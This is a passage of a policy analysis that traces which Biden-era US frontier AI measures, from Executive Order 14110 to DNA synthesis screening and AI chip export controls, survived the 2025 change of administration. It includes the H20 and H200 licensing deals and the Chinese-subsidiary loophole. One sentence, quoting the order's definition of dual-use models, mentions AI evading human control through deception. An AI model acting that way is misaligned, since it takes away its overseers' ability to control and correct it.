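# Which Biden-era US frontier AI measures survived the 2025 change of administration

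## The measures in place in January 2025 and what revoking an order does

Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration introduced federal measures on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the chips that train them. The central measure was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. There were also export controls on chips, a government institute for testing models, rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and promises that the White House had negotiated with companies. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Which of the measures survived the change of administration, and were those justified by national security more likely to survive than those justified by safety or civil rights?

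Executive Order 14110 consisted mostly of instructions to agencies, which had carried out most of them by January 2025. Revoking the order did not undo that work, so the revocation alone does not show which measures survived. The justifications for the measures are also hard to separate, because the order mixed security, safety and rights, sometimes in one sentence. The measures differed in legal form as well, so a president can end some with a signature, while ending others takes a long procedure that a court may then review.

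### Executive Order 14110

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers nearly every concern people had about AI at the time. Its opening paragraph lists the dangers of irresponsible use, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by harm to workers and competition, and ending with risks to national security. It then sets out eight principles: AI must be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, guard privacy, manage its own use of AI, and lead other countries in governing the technology.

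Most of the provisions on frontier models are in section 4. Many of them concern the "dual-use foundation model", which section 3 defines as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition therefore covers both ordinary security threats and loss of human control, which researchers usually call a safety problem.

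The order's main duty on companies also mixed national defence with other aims. Developers of the models it covered had to give the Commerce Department information about their training plans, their protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. But the stated reason for the duty was the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", and national defence was one of the listed uses of such AI. The order's definition of red-teaming also included looking for discriminatory outputs.

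Sections 6 to 8 of Executive Order 14110 turned to workers' pay and well-being, discrimination in criminal justice, hiring and housing, and the protection of patients and students. Here the order mostly called for reports and guidance. It could only encourage independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act, because its definition of "agency" excluded them. Even the national security memorandum that section 4.8 commissioned had to set risk practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, as well as promote military and intelligence use of AI. The government's reasons for a measure therefore have to be found in the individual provision, since its origin in the order reveals very little about them.

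### Legal forms and how a president ends them

A president cannot repeal a statute without Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* relays the advice that Congress's own researchers gave on this point before the 2017 transition. But Congress had enacted none of the main frontier AI measures. They relied on powers granted by statutes such as the DPA, and a new president inherits those powers and can choose whether to use them.

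A final rule has the force of law, and an agency normally has to repeal it through the same process it used to make it. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) describes this process. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and publishes a final text, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect. A court can throw out a repeal if the agency doesn't give a reasoned explanation for the change, disregards its own earlier findings of fact, or ignores people who had seriously relied on the old rule. Suspending a published rule doesn't avoid this process, because courts treat a suspension as an amendment. Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act, which allows a joint resolution to cancel a recent rule and bar the agency from issuing another that is substantially the same.

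Agencies can make and repeal rules on military and foreign affairs without the usual notice and comment. A separate provision of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from the usual rulemaking requirements and, with limited exceptions, from the usual provisions for court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, can therefore tighten or drop a chip rule about as fast as it can draft the change. It often uses an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. A chip rule is much easier to remove than a rule on workplace hazards, although the two look equally secure on paper.

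A proposed rule binds no one, and a new administration can leave it unfinished. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes a 2022 appeals court ruling under which a rule counts as final once the government puts it on public inspection, typically one business day before publication.

An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it at any time without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written it into statute. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) gives the example of President George H. W. Bush's order that federal contractors post notices telling employees they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order, George W. Bush revoked the revocation, and Obama revoked that.

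Presidential memoranda are as easy to end as executive orders. According to Good Authority's *Executive orders and their cousins*, an order in principle uses the president's own power, while a memorandum tells an agency to use its power. In practice presidents ignore the distinction, and the Justice Department considers the label legally irrelevant. Guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to act, are also easy to withdraw, since no notice or comment period is needed unless a particular statute requires one. A voluntary agreement with a company is the weakest measure, because the company can stop complying and the government has nothing to repeal.

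### 20 to 23 January 2025

Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked Executive Order 14110 in one line, item (ggg) of section 2 in the Federal Register (2025) text. It lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The introduction to the list criticises diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and inflation, but gives no reason related to AI.

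Section 3 of the same order started two reviews. Trump told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The National Security Advisor had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. This second review covered the October 2024 memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, which was still in force.

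Also on 20 January, Trump froze new regulation. His memorandum, *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (Federal Register, 2025), barred agencies from proposing or issuing any rule until a Trump appointee had approved it. Agencies had to withdraw any unpublished rules they had already sent for publication, and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules that had not yet taken effect. The freeze also covered proposed rules and guidance, which mattered for AI because two of the largest projects under Executive Order 14110, the reporting rules for model developers and for cloud providers, were still proposals.

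The published memorandum allowed exemptions from the freeze for emergencies and "other urgent circumstances". On the same day, the acting budget director told agencies that these included matters of health, safety, finance or national security, "or otherwise" (Vaeth, 2025, *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze*). A safety rule could therefore, in principle, have qualified as well as a security rule. Agencies had to request exemptions case by case.

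Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed three days later. Section 5, in the Federal Register (2025), refers to Executive Order 14110 as already "revoked", so the new order was not what revoked it, even though its first section includes the words "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The new order added a second review, by the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They had to "immediately" review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, and would grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

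The review tested whether each action fitted a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The policy did not explicitly include civil rights or safety, although "human flourishing" is broad enough to cover a good deal. A security measure that reduced American companies' sales could fail the test as easily as pass it, because the policy covered competitiveness as well as security.

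The order singled out only two documents, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, which governed how agencies use and buy AI. It gave OMB, the White House budget office, 60 days to revise them. It also gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan but set no deadline for the review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* mistakenly describes the review as lasting 180 days.

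### What the revocation left standing

Revoking an executive order does not cancel what agencies have done under it, which is why those actions had to be reviewed. An agency that issues a rule or publishes guidance uses powers that Congress gave it. The president's order prompts the action, but once the agency has acted, its action stands until the agency, Congress or a court reverses it. Obama's lawyers evidently thought so. Richards recounts that when Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also told the budget director and agency heads to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them.

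The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal had little substantive effect by itself because agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks. This is true of reports and guidelines, but less true of anything ongoing, since revoking an order ends any duty that rests on it alone. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the revocation halted the pending rules and the requirement for companies to submit safety test results.

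*Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sorts the order's products in a similar way. Finished projects, such as a published guide to the risks of generative AI, were likely to remain available. Guidelines, continuing programmes and regulations were more vulnerable. Work on a measure can also stop while the measure remains legally in force. According to ARI, when a president repeals the order behind their work, civil servants usually start nothing new, wind down whatever the review objects to, and resume normal operations only once the new leadership has endorsed the programme.

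The powers behind the order also survived. Its cloud computing provisions drew on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that Obama had declared in 2015. In a March 2025 letter reporting the revocation to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump wrote that the emergency "remains in effect". The new administration could have written its own cloud rule on the same legal basis.

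Several important measures did not depend on Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within days of the order, and many people thought the order had created it, but ARI points out that the department set it up under its own longstanding authority, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The chip controls were older than the order. The AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing tiers for AI chips, rested on export control law. Biden's order on data centres, Executive Order 14141, was a separate instrument that the U.S. Code dates to 14 January 2025. None of these measures fell within the literal terms of Executive Order 14179, which called for a review of actions taken "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110, so the new administration would have to deal with each of them separately.

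On the morning of 20 January 2025 the main measures were these:

| Measure | Legal form | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced AI chips | BIS rules, mostly interim final rules | October 2022, with later rounds in 2023 and 2024 | Keep chips useful for weapons and military AI out of China |
| Company commitments on testing, information sharing and watermarking | Voluntary agreements | From July 2023 | Safety, security and public trust |
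| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Safe and responsible AI, across security, work, civil rights, consumer protection and innovation |
| Reporting by developers of dual-use foundation models | Duty under Executive Order 14110 and the DPA; BIS proposed rule | October 2023; rule proposed September 2024 | Ensure safe and reliable AI, including for national defence |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST, under existing Commerce Department powers | November 2023 | Test advanced models and develop guidelines for safe AI |
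| Reporting by cloud providers on foreign customers who train large models | Proposed rule | January 2024 | Counter foreign cyber attackers who use American computing services |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Programme led by the National Science Foundation | January 2024 | Give researchers computing power, data and models |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB guidance to agencies | March 2024 | Encourage adoption while managing risks to rights and safety |
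| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Framework tied to federal research funding | April 2024 | Reduce the risk that someone misuses synthetic genetic material |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure development | Voluntary guidance | 2024 | Help developers build safe, secure and trustworthy systems |
| Guidance on AI in hiring, housing and the workplace | Agency guidance | 2024 | Prevent discrimination and protect workers' well-being |
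| M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | OMB guidance to agencies | October 2024 | Manage risk and performance when agencies buy AI |
| NSM-25 | Presidential memorandum | October 2024 | Speed the adoption of trustworthy AI for national security and counter adversaries' use of it |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | January 2025 | Keep advanced chips and some model weights from adversaries while supplying allies |
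| Executive Order 14141 | Executive order | 14 January 2025 | Speed the building of AI data centres on federal land |

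## What counts as survival and as a security rationale

A measure survives formally if its legal instrument, such as a rule, memorandum or agreement, remains in force. It survives functionally if the government still does or requires the same thing, whatever the instrument or office is now called. The two usually go together, but a measure can survive in either sense without the other.

A measure's function can survive the loss of its original form, as when a president cancels a predecessor's document and issues a new one with much the same content. Other measures keep their legal form but lose their function, because officials stop enforcing a rule or a programme loses its staff. A change of name does not show whether form or function has survived. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and only its later work can show whether its function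 changed too.

Counting only instruments would exaggerate how much Trump ended, because a new president has political reasons to reissue an old policy under his own name. But looking only at whether a policy's function continued would miss real losses, such as when a voluntary arrangement replaces a binding rule.

### Outcomes and dates

A measure can end up in one of seven ways:

| Outcome | What happened | Formal survival | Functional survival |
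|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The instrument and its requirements are unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Kept but loosened or tightened | The instrument remains, with weaker or stronger requirements | Yes | Yes, in altered form |
| Replaced by a near equivalent | A new instrument does much the same as the old one | No | Yes |
| Suspended | The instrument still exists, but the government has stopped applying it | Yes | No |
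| Never finished | The measure never reached its final form, and work on it stopped | No | No |
| Withdrawn | The government ended the measure and put nothing similar in its place | No | No |
| Revived | The government dropped the function and later took it up again | Either | Yes, after a gap |

A later measure counts as a "near equivalent" only if it imposes the same kind of duty on roughly the same people. Without this limit, almost any later AI policy could count as the successor of an earlier one. A measure counts as revived only if the government had dropped it without ordering a successor. The comparison is with the version that existed on 20 January 2025, because the Biden administration had already changed some of its measures before it left office.

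Whether a measure survived also depends on the date chosen. NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI, outlasted 2025, but Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026. Survival is therefore judged at the end of 2025 and again in December 2026. The first date covers the new administration's first year, when it was still working through the reviews Trump had ordered in January. By the second, it had had time to write replacements and react to new events, so a measure that returned in 2026 may have done so because of those events rather than its original justification.

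### Three tests of a security rationale

A security rationale is a justification by threats from foreign states, weapons, cyberattack or military need, as stated when the measure was made. Three kinds of evidence help to establish whether a measure had one:

- **Legal authority.** Did the government use a power that Congress granted for defence, foreign threats or export control?
- **Stated purpose.** What reason appears in the measure itself, or in the order that commissioned it?
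- **Supporters' arguments.** How did the officials, legislators and outside groups who wanted the measure make the case for it?

For some measures, the tests give the same result. The chip controls rest on export control law, and their stated aim was to keep chips useful for weapons out of China. M-24-10, the guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, rests on the Office of Management and Budget's authority over agencies, and its stated aim was to manage risks to rights and safety while encouraging adoption.

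But each kind of evidence can mislead. Government lawyers pick whichever statute gives them the power they need, so their choice may be weak evidence of motive. For example, the reporting duty on model developers rested on the DPA, a defence law, though much of the public saw it as a safety measure. Drafters often list several purposes to satisfy different audiences. Supporters disagree with each other and adjust their arguments to whoever is listening.

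A measure passes a test if security is the main reason found there. It has a security rationale if it passes two or three tests, a mixed rationale if it passes one, and a safety, rights or other rationale if it passes none. This rule is crude because it weights the tests equally even though some are more informative than others, so a split between them is worth recording along with the result.

### Why the evidence has to predate January 2025

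Supporters of a measure had good reason to change their vocabulary after Trump took office. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) finds considerable continuity between the administrations and describes the most notable early change as one of framing, with the new administration avoiding the word "safety". The paper cites Vice President JD Vance, who dismissed worry about safety as "hand-wringing" and said that building would decide the future of AI.

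In that climate, anyone who wanted to save a programme would describe it as a security measure. If the classification relied on those descriptions, nearly all the surviving measures would look like security measures, and the conclusion that security predicted survival would be circular.

The rationale given for a measure can change, as it has for DNA synthesis screening. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to "manage the risks of AI" and so gain the technology's benefits in biology. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued instead that mandatory screening would help American companies and effectively set the standard for Chinese suppliers who wanted American customers. That argument, even if sound,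 is not evidence of why the Biden administration acted.

The cut-off does not eliminate strategic wording, since supporters in 2023 also chose arguments they thought would persuade. But they could not have fitted those arguments to decisions the next administration had not yet made.

### A worked example: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA and RNA to order from a sequence the customer supplies. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without a natural sample, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The main precaution is screening, in which the supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer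 is.

Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A federal advisory board had proposed requiring federally funded researchers to use suppliers who screen in 2006, so the framework's central idea is 17 years older than Executive Order 14110.

In Section 4.4(b) of that order, Biden turned the idea into policy by telling OSTP to write a framework that would encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and telling funding agencies to make use of the framework a condition of their grants. OSTP released the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin source, but the revision narrowed this to those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The September version is the one to compare with later policy.

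From 26 April 2025, federally funded life scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers who followed the framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, so the condition could influence most of the market without a general law.

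The biosecurity policy was unusual among Biden's AI measures because it applied risk controls to grants. M-24-10 expressly exempted grants from its risk practices, a contrast noted in *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of federal grant notices.

Suppliers would declare their own compliance. Biden had also asked NIST for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for a way to stress-test screening, but according to Epstein and colleagues neither agency had produced these when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The framework had been written by then, but the system for verifying compliance was incomplete, and the main requirement was still three months from taking effect.

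#### Its rationale

The framework fails the test of legal authority because agencies would have enforced it through their ordinary power to attach conditions to research grants, which has no particular connection with defence.

The screening provision passes the test of stated purpose, though less cleanly than a chip rule does. Section 4.4 deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the provision aimed to reduce the misuse of synthetic genetic material. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, on the website of the Health Department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the aim as keeping dangerous sequences from individuals with no legitimate need for them. This is a concern about weapons, but it is at least as much about lone attackers as about foreign states.

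Supporters' arguments before 2025 also leaned towards security. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists American policy actions on screening by date. The earlier entries include the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, the Pentagon's 2023 Biodefense Posture Review, and an April 2024 paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. A July 2023 Senate bill, the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, had both "safety" and "security" in its title.

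The framework has a security rationale in two passes out of three, but a reasonable reader could still call that rationale mixed. The framework came from an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and OSTP's announcement put the risks of AI first. NIST's page on its screening work, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, covers unintentional as well as deliberate misuse. People worried about advanced AI also took an interest in the framework as AI policy. For example, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, explained it as a response to the misuse of advanced models.

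#### Its fate

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the funding condition was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework. The order kept the aim of "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening (quoted in EBRC 2025, a response from a consortium of engineering biologists). The order also sought to extend screening to research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens falls into this category.

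OSTP missed the deadline. Mehta and Hopkins describe the new version as still pending in March 2026. In a June letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked OSTP whether the administration was considering tighter standards.

Experts disagree about the framework's status during this gap. Epstein and colleagues write that Trump's order "countermanded" the funding requirements. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as remaining in place until OSTP revised it. The second reading fits the legal text better, since an order to revise or replace a document does not cancel it. The first is probably closer to what happened in practice, because agencies had little reason to enforce a text that the president had told OSTP to rewrite. "Suspended" best describes the framework at the end of 2025, but that depends on how agencies behaved. Based on the legal text alone, it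 would count as "kept".

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* as stricter than the old framework on most points:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
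|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that suppliers comply | Suppliers' own declarations | Screening systems that NIST has verified, and a public list of approved suppliers |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |
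| Suppliers' records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Full effect | October 2026 | October 2027 |

Institutions that break the new rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The hoped-for extension to private buyers did not happen. The policy only encourages suppliers to screen everyone's orders, and bills to require this screening are still before Congress.

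The outcome for December 2026 is "replaced by a near equivalent", and the replacement is stricter. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, confirms that the policy replaces the 2024 framework. The framework therefore did not survive formally, but it survived functionally because the same buyers face the same kind of duty. "Revived" would be wrong under the rule above, since Trump ordered a successor in the same document that put the framework in doubt.

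This classification faces two serious objections. First, the new requirements are still being phased in, so as of December 2026 the government has promised this function more than it has performed it. Second, there may have been little to survive. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying coverage in the journal *Science*, describes screening before November 2026 as voluntary. On that view, the Biden measure was never finished, and the Trump administration produced the first real requirement. "Replaced" is still the better description because of the continuity in wording, buyers and method, but the second objection has some force because the funding condition had barely begun when Trump ordered its revision.

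The outcome also does not prove that the security rationale saved screening. Mehta and Hopkins stress that the industry broadly supported binding requirements, which is rare, and many large suppliers were already screening their orders. The replacement could still fail in practice. NIST must write the standards and test the screening systems by October 2027, and its duties under the policy depend on funding it may not get.

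## Export controls on AI chips

The chip controls are the oldest of the main measures, and their security rationale is hard to dispute. They rest on export control law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Supporters in both parties made the same case, so the controls pass all three tests. They remain in force, but since January 2025 the Trump administration has tightened them, licensed exceptions in return for money, and tightened them again.

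### How the controls work

BIS keeps a list of goods that need a licence for export to some or all countries. Advanced AI chips appear on it under the code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

A chip's place on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Including the bit length makes chips comparable, since many handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Nvidia's brochures often give double that speed, which the chip reaches only when it can skip many zeros, but BIS uses the lower figure.

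Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 is also covered if its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is high enough. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed below the main threshold.

Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on the destination and where the buyer is headquartered. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the 2023 rules, BIS would normally refuse licences for these countries and for Macau. Sales to groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam and the Gulf states, also needed a licence, but BIS would normally grant it. Sales to most close allies needed no licence. However, a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese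 company's subsidiary even if the subsidiary is in a country such as Singapore.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls on exports from the United States alone would not cover them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery.

### What each Biden rule added

The October 2022 rule created the 3A090 entry and restricted chipmaking equipment and parts for Chinese supercomputers. A chip needed a licence only if it had processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had essentially the same TPP as the banned A100 and H100 but connections slow enough to fall below the second threshold, so Chinese companies could still buy them. The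 Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) submitted its comments three months after the October rule, when it was already in force.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by dropping the condition on connection speed and introducing performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to groups D:1 and D:4 and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. At that TPP, a chip needed a licence only if its performance density was 3.2 or more, and the H20's is about 2.9. The H20 was poor for training large models, but its fast memory made it good at running models that were already trained.

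The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 2 December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Chinese chip designers needed this memory and had trouble making it. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), describes eight new entries on the control list and changes to eight others, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The rule also widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

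In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries had been relying on customers to describe their chips honestly, but in 2024 analysts found processors made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's AI hardware, apparently because another customer had ordered them for Huawei. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

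BIS cited national security as a reason for the foundry rule and also said that members of the public had asked for clearer procedures. The rule protected careful foundries as well as restricting them, which may have helped it last. The Trump administration kept it, and in November 2026 narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

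### The H20 and the H200

Trump's first change to the chip controls tightened them. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying the company, without rewriting 3A090. Nvidia warned investors that unsold stock and purchase commitments could cost it up to $5.5 billion.

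The policy lasted about three months, until Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had originally asked for 20%. At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published any regulation requiring the payment.

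On 8 December 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule published on 15 January 2026, added the new policy to the regulations. Under the rule, BIS considers applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

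The Federal Register text attaches several conditions to these licences. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Independent testers in the United States must confirm each shipment's specifications before it leaves for China.

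The testing requirement also helped the government collect a 25% tariff that Trump imposed on imports of certain advanced chips on 14 January, the day before the rule's publication. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, so the government can charge the tariff when the chip arrives.

For five Nvidia chips, the position in China changed as follows:

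| Chip | TPP | 20 January 2025 | After the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Licence needed, refusal presumed | Licence needed, refusal presumed |

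### Can a control survive if the government sells licences?

The controls formally survived, since the list entry and the licence requirement stayed in place and BIS could still refuse any application. Whether they still worked in practice depends on the chip.

The August agreement on the H20 eased the April restriction but was still stricter than the rules in place in January 2025. In January, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. Under the agreement, it needed one and was expected to pay. The H200 decision, however, loosened the Biden-era controls. Biden's rules aimed to deny China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and the new policy allowed sales of chips with more than four times that TPP. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20.

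The administration mainly argued that a ban would help Huawei, because Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its products and compete abroad. This argument is about security as well as commerce, since a strong Chinese chip industry would make later American controls less effective. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while withholding the best chips.

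Critics replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, partly because of the controls on chipmaking equipment. American chips would therefore add to China's supply instead of displacing Huawei's. The Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that it intended to build up a domestic industry whatever Washington allowed. The critics seem to have the better case on this point, at least while Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand.

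Trump also defended the sales by saying the chips were old, and called the H20 obsolete. That was fair relative to Nvidia's newest products, but what matters is how the chips compare with those a Chinese company could otherwise get. A developer can also make up for slower chips by using more of them and spending more on electricity and equipment.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the payments gave the government an incentive to grant licences. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, argued that they put a price on American security. Their legality was also in doubt, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Collecting the money as an import tariff made the H200 arrangement easier to defend than the H20 one.

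A payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. The volume cap and customer checks might limit the danger, but they are much weaker than refusing the sale. So for chips up to the level of the H200, a control meant to deny China computing power now regulates and taxes the trade instead. It still serves its original purpose for newer chips.

Trade diplomacy also affected the controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they owned. After a truce between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, it suspended this rule for a year from 10 November, according to the Federal Register. The rule was Trump's own measure, not Biden's, but its suspension shows that a security justification was not enough to protect a rule from negotiation.

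### The confusion over Chinese subsidiaries

The government may also have unintentionally loosened one control in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that the rule had moved some existing licence requirements to another part of the regulations. Companies began to ask whether those requirements had lapsed along with the new ones. If so, a supplier might be able to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence.

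At the end of May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington. BIS responded on 31 May with guidance that sellers did need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. It maintained that this requirement had applied since November 2023. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that some officials privately disagreed and thought their own policy had left a gap.

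BIS's reading is the safer one for companies to follow, since the government could still penalise past sales. But a licence requirement does little to restrain sellers who believe it is suspended, so the control may have been less effective for about a year, even though the government considered the law unchanged. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but the dates it gives span less time than that. There is no reliable public figure for how many chips companies sold under this belief.

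### The Megaspeed case

A larger problem was that the controls applied to the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could still use chips remotely in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that Nvidia could not ship to China and rent them to Chinese customers.

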